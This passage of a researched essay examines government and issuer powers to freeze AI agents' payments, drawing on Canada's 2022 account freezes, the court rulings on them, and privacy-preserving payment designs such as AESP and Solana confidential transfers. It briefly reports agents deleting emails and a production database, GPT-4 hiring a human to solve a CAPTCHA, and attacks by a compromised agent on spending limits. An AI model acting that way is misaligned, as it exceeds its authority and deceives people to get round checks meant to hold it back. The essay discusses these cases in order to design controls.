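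Denton also claims that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy, which is probably too strong. The agents that deleted a Meta director's emails and a company's production database did so without paying anyone. Neither caused large-scale harm, but a payment block would not have stopped them, because it limits only what an agent can buy.

### The power to observe and the power to block

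The theory behind the proposal comes from political science. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks concentrate around a few hubs, and that states with authority over those hubs can use them against others. They examine two mechanisms in case studies of SWIFT and the internet: the "panopticon effect", by which a state gathers valuable information from the network, and the "chokepoint effect", by which it denies an adversary access.

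Farrell and Newman wrote about states acting against foreign adversaries. A government that used the same powers on agents would often be using them on its own residents, because an agent's money belongs to a person or a company.

Monitoring payments affects many more people than blocking them, because someone has to look through ordinary payments to find the ones the government wants to stop. Denton compares payments with the advanced chips used to train AI models, which governments can control because they are easy to detect, count and withhold, and because few companies make them. Payments share most of these features, but almost everyone makes payments, whereas few organizations buy advanced chips in bulk. A record of someone's payments can reveal their illnesses, religion and politics. To stop an agent from buying computing power for copies of itself, a bank would have to recognize both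 the agent and the purchase, and it might also see the owner's pharmacy bills.

### The limits Denton concedes

Denton acknowledges that an agent could hold crypto and pay under a pseudonym, out of reach of the usual hubs. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity still involves the regulated financial system, "at least at present", and that authorities could watch the exchanges where people convert crypto to ordinary money. Denton also expects hubs such as stablecoin issuers to emerge within crypto.

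The Binance theft supports both the expectation and the worry, since issuers froze the stolen stablecoins but not the ether and bitcoin. An agent that earned and spent ether without converting it would never use an exchange, but for now it would have trouble buying much of what it might need with ether.

Denton doesn't expect perfect enforcement, only enough friction to discourage unwanted behavior. The article leaves open who should hold the powers, who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority, and how to distinguish a person's activity from an agent's as people delegate more decisions. The last question matters most for a freeze, because a rule that applies only to agents can't work unless someone can identify them.

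### How Canada froze the accounts

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of vehicles to Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 restrictions, including a vaccination requirement for cross-border truckers. They blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks, while other protesters blocked border crossings. On February 14, the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. It issued an economic order the next day.

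The order told banks, credit unions, crowdfunding platforms and others to stop dealing with any "designated person". A designated person was anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, in activities that the emergency regulations banned, such as joining an assembly likely to breach the peace, traveling to one or providing property to support one. Banks had to keep checking whether they held such a person's property and report any they found, along with any related transactions, to the federal police (the RCMP) or the intelligence service.

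Most of the names came from the police. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the RCMP gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and entities. Some were suspects in investigations by the Ottawa and Ontario police, and others were connected to vehicles parked downtown. Nobody contacted the suspects first. In its *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022), the RCMP said it never gave banks a list of donors.

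The 57 names led to freezes on about 257 accounts, or four to five per name. Other counts differ, partly because they come from different days and may include credit cards and credit lines. A government answer in Parliament, available on openparliament.ca, puts the total on February 21 at about 280 financial products and C$7.9 million, of which C$3.8 million belonged to one payment processor. The Government of Canada's briefing note *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) says that a financial institution froze that account "proactively", which suggests that almost half of the money was stopped on the institution's own initiative.

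The police also shared 253 bitcoin addresses with crypto companies. The Logic's *Who, us?* reported that an alert barred trading platforms from dealing with the listed addresses and required them to report any attempted transactions. The platforms could refuse to handle sales of bitcoin from those addresses, but they couldn't freeze coins that people held themselves. Denton describes the same partial control over crypto.

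Banks began lifting the freezes on February 21, after the RCMP told them that the people it had named no longer seemed to be taking part. The government revoked the emergency measures on February 23, so the order was in force for about eight days. By then, according to the briefing note, banks had unfrozen the vast majority of accounts or approved them for unfreezing.

The order gave account holders no procedure for challenging a freeze. They could leave the protest and hope the police noticed and told the bank. It was also unclear who had made the decision. According to the briefing note, only financial institutions had discretion to freeze and unfreeze accounts, but testimony in the House of Commons on behalf of the banks described the measures as a legal obligation. A protester who complained to the bank could therefore have been sent to the government, and vice versa.

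### What the two courts decided

Civil liberties groups and several protesters, including two whose banks had frozen their accounts, challenged the measures in court. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled largely in their favor in January 2024. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the result in January 2026, but disagreed with Mosley about the freeze itself. Both rulings applied the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, whose section 8 protects people against unreasonable search or seizure.

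| Question | Federal Court, 2024 | Federal Court of Appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government have lawful grounds to declare an emergency? | No | No |
| Did the ban on assemblies violate freedom of expression? | Yes, because it covered people who merely stood on Parliament Hill with a placard | Yes, because it covered peaceful protesters and even people who brought them food or water |
| Did it violate freedom of peaceful assembly? | No | The court declined to decide, but did not endorse Mosley's reasoning |
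| Was freezing an account a search or seizure? | Yes, most people would call it a seizure | No, because section 8 protects privacy and not property |
| Was it unreasonable to make banks give the police financial information? | Yes, because no objective standard applied | Yes, because there was no warrant, the standard was low and nobody could challenge the decision |

The appeal court in effect separated the two powers that Farrell and Newman describe. Blocking an account did not by itself violate section 8, because it didn't reveal the customer's finances to anyone, but reporting the customer's transactions to the police did violate it. The judges called this warrantless sharing the "most egregious problem" with the order, because the information could serve as evidence against the customer. They added that the order had effectively made the banks agents of the RCMP.

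This doesn't mean that the freezes were lawful, because they depended on an emergency declaration that both courts found the government had no authority to make. The province of Saskatchewan also argued that freezing an account without even minimal safeguards denied people due process under an older law, the Canadian Bill of Rights. The appeal court didn't rule on this argument because the parties with frozen accounts hadn't raised it.

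The judges were especially critical of how banks were to find designated persons beyond the police list. The order described no method, and when the banks asked for guidance, the RCMP told them to "leverage the news" and use information from the internet and social media. The appeal court found this "troubling in the extreme". An RCMP superintendent had also acknowledged under cross-examination that the force required only "bare belief" before sharing a name.

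The freezes also affected people who had not joined the protests. When a bank froze a joint account, a protester's spouse lost access too. Mosley noted that someone with no connection to the protests could be unable to pay for household necessities, and that nobody seemed to have looked for a solution.

### The government's defense

Both courts accepted that the government faced a real crisis. The Ottawa police had lost control of the city center, and the blockade of the country's busiest border crossing had affected more than $390 million in trade each day. On the morning of the declaration, police in Coutts, Alberta, seized 14 firearms and arrested 11 people, four of whom they charged with conspiracy to commit murder. Cabinet couldn't know where the next blockade would appear or whether someone would start shooting.

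The government argued that the freezes were meant only to persuade people to leave, applied to a person only while that person took part, and were much gentler than removing people by force. It said they had to cover the whole country because the protesters and their money came from all over it, and that an exception for joint accounts would have let protesters keep spending through their spouses. It argued that sharing information let banks lift freezes quickly as well as impose them, because a bank can't tell on its own who has left a protest. It also said the order filled gaps in the law, which had not required crowdfunding platforms to report suspicious payments or banks to stop serving people involved in illegal blockades.

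An official inquiry largely agreed. Its commissioner, Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for using emergency powers, although better policing could have made them unnecessary, according to CTV News' *9 things you might have missed in the Emergencies Act inquiry report*. The Post Millennial's *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes* reports that he considered the freezes appropriate but wanted a clearer way to get accounts unfrozen, and thought it unjust to freeze someone's account because of a spouse's actions.

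The government has appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada. It says the lower courts engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). It argues that judges should ask only whether officials acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, or future governments will be unable to respond to a crisis. The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that it agreed on October 22 to hear the appeal. Filing deadlines run until May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date.

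The hindsight argument is persuasive on whether there was an emergency, since that depended on predictions, but it is much weaker on the missing safeguards. One alternative the appeal court suggested was a rule that police could not use the banks' information in prosecutions without a court's permission. The government didn't need to know how the protests would end to write that rule.

The effect of the freezes is also hard to judge. Traffic was moving again at Ontario's three blocked crossings before the order took effect. In Ottawa, the protests lost momentum after the freezes began, but police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles between February 17 and 21. The freezes may have persuaded some drivers to leave, but the arrests and towing would have helped clear the streets even without the freezes.

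### What carries over to agents

Suppose a married couple share a bank account, and one spouse has an agent that orders the family's groceries. One weekend the agent also buys sandwiches for people at a protest that blocks a road. Under Canada's 2022 regulations, this purchase could have made the agent's owner a designated person, and the bank would have had to freeze the couple's joint account. If the bank could instead suspend only the agent's card token, the agent could no longer buy sandwiches or groceries, but either spouse could still go to the supermarket and pay the rent.

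This narrower freeze suits Denton's purpose better than it would have suited Canada's. Canada wanted to change people's behavior, and a freeze does that by making life difficult. If an agent is malfunctioning or under an attacker's control, it is enough to stop its payments, so there is little reason to cut off the owner as well. But a government given this narrower power could still freeze the whole account if it wanted to put pressure on the owner.

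The difference may also shrink over time. For someone who can't easily shop without an agent, perhaps because of a disability, suspending the agent comes close to freezing their money.

Denton's emphasis on reversibility needs a similar qualification. The Canadian freezes were highly reversible, and most ended within days. But the first ruling came almost two years later, and a request to suspend the measures while they were in force became moot when the government revoked them. A short freeze can end before any judge examines it, but a rent payment missed during the freeze may have consequences long afterward. The power Denton proposes to deny agents service in "high-risk situations" could raise the same problem, especially since the article doesn't define the term. Although the Emergencies Act defined the emergencies it covered, two courts found that the government had gone beyond it.

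A freeze on agents could also reach many more people than Canada's did. If a government ordered card networks to stop every payment by a popular platform's agent, millions of users might lose a service at once. The order would need no list of names, so it would reveal little about anyone. But to stop one agent and leave the others alone, the bank must be able to tell them apart.

### Identifying the agent

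The loss of privacy depends on how the agent pays. With a registered card token, the loss is small, because the couple's bank would have seen the payment to the sandwich shop anyway and would learn only that software made it. If the agent uses an ordinary card number, the bank has the same trouble recognizing the agent as JPMorgan does, and might have to freeze the whole card.

Stablecoin wallets are a harder case, because nothing on the ledger marks a payment as an agent's. Denton proposes registering them. Addresses alone would be enough to block an agent, but a government would probably also want the name of a person or company to hold responsible. Owners would benefit somewhat too, since nobody can notify an unknown owner of a freeze. But the register would also link that name to every payment from the address, including those made before registration. If one agent does all of someone's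 shopping, every purchase would be linked to their name.

The owners of dangerous agents are also the least likely to register them. An unregistered agent could use a person's card or pay someone to buy things on its behalf. Denton mentions that GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit in 2023 to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. To catch agents that pass as people, banks would have to check everyone's payments for signs of automation. Denton's two-tier system would leave people free to spend as they do now, but enforcing the boundary between the tiers could mean monitoring everyone's payments more closely.

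The Canadian order similarly required banks to determine "on a continuing basis" whether any of their customers was a designated person, although the police list had only 57 names. Freezing the accounts required much less information, because a bank that had been told which accounts to block could do so without sending the customers' transactions to the police.

A law on agents could keep these two flows of information separate. The authority would send the bank an agent's identifier and a reason for the freeze, and the bank would confirm the block without reporting what the agent had bought. Investigators would have to ask a judge for the purchase records or the owner's name. The appeal court's other suggestions would also work for agents, including a higher standard of suspicion, reliable sources for identification and a way for those affected to challenge the decision. Some existing rules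 provide part of this protection. The EU requires banks to explain a block, and the GENIUS Act requires that a "lawful order" be open to appeal. Denton suggests that central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority might hold the powers over agents, but doesn't discuss how an owner would contest their use.

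## AESP and encrypted stablecoin transfers: designs that try to keep both the freeze and the privacy

A law can forbid a bank to share payment records, but the bank still has them. Some designers try to build privacy into the payment software instead, so that outsiders can't follow a user's payments but someone can still halt them. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes such a design for AI agents, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, which gives the user a freeze button and lets the agent use a different address for each payment.

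Suppose a counselor has an agent that collects fees and pays bills. If twenty clients each pay $50 in USDC for a session to the same address, any of them can look it up on the public ledger and find the addresses of the other 19. The counselor wants to prevent this and to be able to stop the agent if it starts sending money to strangers.

### AESP's eight checks

In AESP, the agent can't sign payments itself. It sends each request to a policy engine, ordinary code that checks the request against the user's rules in a fixed order. The limits below come from the policy Wang plans to use for testing.

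| Order | Check | Wang's test policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the amount within the limit for one payment? | 100 units of the currency |
| 2 | Is it within the permitted hours? | 9:00 to 21:00 |
| 3 | Is the recipient's address on the approved list? | 10 addresses |
| 4 | Is the blockchain on the approved list? | 3 blockchains |
| 5 | Is this type of operation on the approved list? | 4 types |
| 6 | Has the agent already made a successful payment under this policy? | If not, the user must review it |
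| 7 | Will enough money remain afterward? | At least 10 units |
| 8 | Is the payment within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets? | 500, 2,000 and 5,000 units |

If a request passes all eight checks, the software signs the payment without anyone's approval. If the request fails any check, it goes to the user for review and expires after 30 minutes by default. The user needs a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget.

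In AESP, each token has its own limits, and a payment in a token without a limit doesn't pass automatically. If Nik Pash had used AESP with limits only for SOL, the transfer of 52 million LOBSTAR tokens would have gone to him for approval, and the software wouldn't have needed their price. But each of the agent's ordinary gifts of about $300 would also have needed his approval.

When an agent has several policies, a payment has to satisfy only one of them, so adding a stricter policy doesn't restrain the agent while a looser one is active. In Circle's wallet, by contrast, the stricter of two limits applies.

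The list of approved recipients also works poorly with one-time addresses. If the counselor's landlord used AESP too and gave a new address for each month's rent, every payment would fail the third check.

### The emergency freeze

The user freezes an agent by signing a command with their key and sending it from a phone or browser extension. The software then rejects all of the agent's pending reviews and blocks every new action. The freeze remains in place after a restart. The agent can ask for it to end but can't lift it. This is safer than Circle's wallet, where an agent that reads its owner's email could undo a limit.

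The freeze doesn't recall payments that the software has already signed and released, the same gap that *TrustBound* describes. It also doesn't affect money already in escrow or other programs' permissions to draw on the account. The user has to cancel those separately on the blockchain.

Wang also describes attacks that could work before the user reacts. An attacker who controls the agent could wait until 9:00 and spend the whole daily budget within seconds. Under the test policy, the counselor could lose up to $500, and only to approved recipients. The attacker could also send 50 review requests in half an hour, hoping the user starts approving them without reading them. AESP doesn't limit the number of requests, but a freeze clears them all at once.

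Wang's recommended setup keeps the keys, the rules and the freeze status in a separate process. That process reads the amount and recipient from the payment it is about to sign, so an agent can't describe a $500 payment as a $5 one. If a developer gives the agent direct access to the signing functions, a compromised agent can ignore both the checks and the freeze. The guarantees also fail if an attacker controls the user's phone.

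### A new address for each payment

To create addresses, AESP uses HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. In simplified form, the private key for payment $n$ is

$$k_n = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{root secret}, \text{label}_n).$$

The label contains the agent's identifier, the payment's direction (incoming or outgoing), a counter and a transaction identifier. The software computes the address from the new key. It can repeat the calculation later to recover the key, but an observer can't tell from two addresses whether they come from the same secret. To save time, the software prepares five addresses in advance.

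The user can choose among three privacy levels. They also determine how much an issuer can stop by blacklisting one address.

| Level | Where the counselor's clients pay | What blacklisting that address stops |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The main vault | Everything in the vault |
| Basic | One address for all the agent's incoming payments on that blockchain | All $1,000 from the 20 clients |
| Isolated | A new address for each payment | $50 |

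The counselor still needs to know which payments belong to the business. For each one-time address, AESP creates an encrypted audit tag that records the agent, the policy, the address and other details. The tags stay on the user's system unless the user also archives them in permanent storage. Archiving preserves the tags if the computer is lost, but the counselor couldn't delete the archived copies if someone later obtained the decryption key.

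This privacy ends when the money returns to the main vault, because the ledger shows each address paying into it. The agent can't yet spend directly from the one-time addresses, so the money has to return. By default, the software collects it about every four hours, in batches of five addresses with pauses of 10 to 60 minutes between batches. It varies the timing and shuffles the order, which makes it harder to guess in advance which addresses belong together. But Wang acknowledges this doesn't hide the destination.

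This is a serious weakness for the counselor, because within about eight hours all 20 addresses would have paid into the same vault, and anyone could trace each client's $50 to it. Outgoing payments may have even less protection. If the vault funds a one-time address, the ledger links the two before the agent pays anyone.

### $50 on each of 20 addresses

Suppose the 20 payments have arrived at 20 isolated addresses and the software hasn't collected them yet. The counselor sees a suspicious review request and freezes the agent. The software then signs nothing more for this agent from any address, so all $1,000 stays where it is. If the software had released one $50 transfer just before the freeze, only the other $950 would stay. Other clients can still pay in. The counselor only has to tell the software which agent to freeze, and can still recover the money with the root secret.

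If Circle instead blacklists one of the addresses, $50 stops and the other $950 can still move. The counselor can't free the $50 without Circle's help. To stop all 20, Circle would need to know more:

- **A list of the addresses.** The counselor's decrypted audit tags would provide one. It would stop the $1,000, but a 21st client could pay to a new address that isn't on the list.
- **The root secret.** This could reveal future addresses too, but anyone who has it can also spend the money, so no user should hand it over.
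- **A pattern on the ledger.** Twenty payments of exactly $50 in one week might look related. But a block based on the amount would also hit strangers who charge $50.
- **The vault's address.** After the software has collected the money, Circle can stop all of it with one blacklist entry.

The counselor could give Circle the list voluntarily, or Circle could get it through a court order or from a register of agents' addresses like the one Denton proposes.

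### Wang's planned tests

Wang has released working software with 208 tests of its functions but reports no results on how well the design protects money. The planned evaluation uses 1,500 artificial payment requests, 1,000 of them attacks and 500 legitimate. Wang hypothesizes that AESP will automatically block at least 90% of the attacks while blocking or sending for review at most 5% of the legitimate requests, and that it will add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical payment.

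Even if the test confirmed the security hypothesis, the result would be weak evidence. About 950 of the attacks break at least one of the policy's own rules, so an engine that applies the rules correctly should catch 95% of them. The other 50 or so, such as a quick series of payments that uses up the daily budget, obey every rule individually, so the engine would presumably approve them. It is also unclear what would count as an automatic block, since AESP normally refers a request to the user when it fails a check.

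A separate test would simulate 1,000 transactions and try to work out which addresses belong together. None of the planned tests checks whether an agent could reach the keys by another route, although the whole design depends on the agent being unable to do so.

### Solana's confidential transfers

AESP hides which payments belong together but not their amounts. Solana's confidential transfers encrypt amounts and balances but leave the sender, the recipient and the owner of each account visible, according to Solana's *Confidential Transfer Integration Guide*. If the counselor used one account, an observer could see who the clients were but not what they paid.

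The encryption lets the token's program update a balance without reading it. ZkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers* (2025), an audit of the code, explains the method. It uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, $G$ and $H$. Computers can easily add such points or multiply them by a number, but they can't practically work backward to find a large multiplier. The recipient has a secret number $s$ and a public key $P = s^{-1}H$. To encrypt an amount $x$, the sender picks a random number $r$ and computes

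$$C = xG + rH, \qquad D = rP.$$

The recipient calculates $sD = rH$ and subtracts it from $C$, which leaves $xG$. The recipient then searches for $x$, which is practical because the software splits amounts into small parts. Adding two encrypted amounts gives the encrypted sum, so the program can add a $50 payment to the counselor's balance without decrypting either one.

The token's issuer can also name an auditor. The sender then computes another $D$ with the auditor's public key, so the auditor can read the amount the same way the recipient does. Solana's *Confidential Transfer Issuer Guide* explains that one auditor key can decrypt every transfer amount for the token. The issuer can add, change or remove an auditor later.

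Because the amounts are encrypted, each transfer includes zero-knowledge proofs to prevent cheating. These let a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. One proof shows that the sender calculated the new balance correctly. Another shows that the sender encrypted the amount properly for everyone entitled to read it, so the sender can't show the auditor a false figure. A range proof shows that neither the amount nor the remaining balance is negative, because a negative value would let the sender create money from nothing.

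A simple zero-knowledge proof shows that someone knows the secret number $w$ behind a public key $P = wH$:

1. The prover picks a random number $k$ and sends $K = kH$.
2. The checker replies with a random number $c$.
3. The prover sends $z = k + cw$, and the checker accepts if $zH = K + cP$.

A prover who doesn't know $w$ could prepare a correct answer for one value of $c$, but would almost certainly receive another. The random $k$ masks $w$, so the checker learns nothing about it. On a blockchain nobody sends $c$, so the prover computes it by hashing the proof's other components.

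### The freeze on encrypted balances

An issuer with freeze authority can freeze an account without knowing its balance. The issuer needs the account's address, which confidential transfers leave public. Solana's *Freeze Account* describes freezing one token account at a time, which stops that account from receiving, sending or destroying tokens until someone lifts the freeze.

An issuer can still compare senders and recipients with a sanctions list and follow payments from one account to the next. But it can't apply a rule about large or unusual amounts unless it has the auditor key or the owner discloses the figures. The exception is money entering or leaving the encrypted part of an account, because the ledger shows those amounts. If a client moves $50 in, pays the counselor, and the counselor immediately moves $50 out, an observer can easily guess the fee.

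An issuer can also require accounts to get its approval before they use confidential transfers. It could ask for an identity check at that point, so it would have a name for every account that hides its amounts.

### A year offline

Confidential transfers are available again, after a serious flaw took them offline for about a year. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a researcher found a way to forge the proofs. The software had left one component out of the hash that produces $c$. An attacker could have used that component to make a false proof pass, and then created unlimited tokens or emptied someone's confidential balance. Engineers switched the feature off the day after the researcher reported the flaw, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

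The zkSecurity audit that followed took two consultants four weeks and found no serious vulnerabilities. Confidential transfers returned to Solana mainnet on June 17, 2026, according to Solana Compass' *Confidential Transfers Return to Solana Mainnet After Year-Long Security Pause* (2026).

When the flaw came to light, three large stablecoins, PYUSD, AUSD and USDG, included the feature, but none had switched it on for customers. An issuer must include the feature when it creates a token and can't add it later.

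Newer products build on the same idea. In November 2026, Helius launched Privacy Rings, which offer confidential balances and transfers on Solana, according to NewsBTC's *Helius Launches Solana Privacy Rings With Confidential Balances and Transfers* (2026). Helius's documentation lists possible controls that include freezing a balance during an investigation, blocking risky recipients and letting an auditor see payments. Another lets a chosen party move a user's money, which goes well beyond a freeze. A customizable version was still under audit in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Mumtaz Cites Confidential Lending as a Solana Privacy Use Case* (2026).

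### Proving that a payment is within the user's limit

Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide the user's instructions. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes a wallet that runs as a program on a blockchain and pays only if the agent proves that the user allowed the payment. The user signs a mandate with a limit, for example $100 for a month's room rental. The agent then proves that the payment is within the limit without revealing the mandate.

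For a price $p$, the agent proves that it knows a limit $L$ and a signature $\sigma$ such that

$$\mathrm{Verify}(\text{user's public key}, L, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad p \le L.$$

If the agent tries to pay $120, it can't produce a valid proof, so the wallet blocks the payment. If it pays $80, the landlord learns that the limit is at least $80 but not that the counselor would have paid $100. This would fix a problem with AP2, where a seller that processes its own payments may see how much more the user was willing to spend.

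Acharya wants the proof to hide the price as well, but an ordinary stablecoin transfer publishes the amount. To keep the amount private, the wallet would also need encryption like Solana's. The design also does little to hide the agent's activity, because the blockchain records the agent's public key and links each payment to the evidence that the user authorized it. These records create a good audit trail, but anyone could use them to follow the agent's spending.

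The user stops the agent by revoking its credential, which the wallet should check before each payment. If the agent signed a request before the revocation but the request arrives afterward, the wallet can still refuse it, whereas AESP's freeze would miss it. An issuer can stop all payments by blacklisting the wallet, since the money sits at one public address.

There is less evidence for Acharya's system than for Solana's transfers. Acharya analyzes the likely attacks but doesn't measure how well the system resists them. Like AP2's designers, Acharya accepts that an agent could still make bad purchases within its limits.

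### Privacy from the public and from the freeze holder

| Design | What it hides | From whom | What a freeze can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESP with isolated addresses | Which payments belong to the same user | The public and the issuer, until the money returns to the vault | The user can stop the agent at every address. The issuer can stop only the addresses it knows. |
| Solana's confidential transfers | Amounts and balances | The public, and the issuer if it has no auditor key | The issuer can stop the whole account. |
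| Acharya's wallet | The user's limits and other conditions | Sellers and the public | The user can revoke the agent's authority. The issuer can block the wallet. |

Hiding payments from the public doesn't have to weaken a freeze. The counselor can see every payment the agent makes and stop them all, even if strangers see only unrelated addresses. A stablecoin issuer with the auditor key could likewise stop an account for sending unusually large sums that nobody else can see.

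An issuer that can't see payments can still freeze them, but it has fewer grounds for doing so. Without the auditor key, a stablecoin issuer on Solana can still obey a court order that names an account or act on a victim's report, but it can't hold every transfer above $10,000 for review. With AESP, Circle could act on a report about one address, but it couldn't carry out an order to freeze all the counselor's money unless someone identified the other 19 addresses. If an agent used both one-time addresses and encrypted amounts, an issuer would know very little about the agent until somebody complained.

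This may explain why other designers also keep addresses public. *Confidential Transfers for Multi-Purpose Tokens on the XRP Ledger* (Cenk, Malhotra and Akinyele, 2026) describes a design for Ripple that encrypts only amounts and balances. Public addresses suit issuers that must check for sanctioned customers, but the design does little for the counselor's clients, who care more about hiding whom they pay than how much.

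### If the auditor abuses or loses the key

An auditor key creates a new danger, because the privacy of every customer's payments depends on keeping that key secret. A dishonest employee could copy it and, since the addresses are already public, learn who paid whom and how much without leaving a trace on the ledger. The victim of a wrongful freeze can see it and the issuer can lift it, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a customer's payments.

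Replacing the key after a theft protects only future transfers. Earlier transfers stay on the ledger, and the stolen key can still decrypt them. Solana advises issuers to guard the key as carefully as one that signs transactions, and to keep old keys if they may need to read old payments. Keeping old keys helps with investigations but also leaves more keys that could be stolen.

An issuer that lost its auditor key could no longer read past amounts, but it could still freeze any account, because freezing uses a different key. If it lost the freeze key instead, it couldn't impose new freezes or lift existing ones. Some newer designs make it easier to replace a lost auditor key. ZkSecurity's *Audit of Aptos Confidential Assets* describes a system on the Aptos blockchain that keeps encrypted balances for auditors so that they can change keys.

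An issuer could reduce the risk of abuse by dividing the key between two organizations, so that neither could read a payment alone. Or it could let each user choose who sees their payments, as OpenZeppelin's software for confidential tokens on Ethereum does. A stolen key would then expose far fewer people. But a thief wouldn't let anyone see their payments, so the issuer would gain no new grounds for a freeze.

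The objection is a good reason not to give every issuer an auditor key, but it doesn't show that private payments and a freeze are incompatible. An issuer that acts only on court orders and reports doesn't need the key. Circle and Tether froze the stolen Binance money because they knew which addresses held it, and those addresses would still be visible if the amounts were encrypted.

Without the key, however, freezes could be less accurate. If a thief bought a $40 cake from the bakery's agent, investigators would see the payment but not its size. They might suspect the bakery of holding millions and ask the issuer to block its account. Solana lets an owner share the key to a single account with a chosen party, so the bakery could prove that it had received only $40 from the thief, but it would also have to show investigators what its other customers paid.
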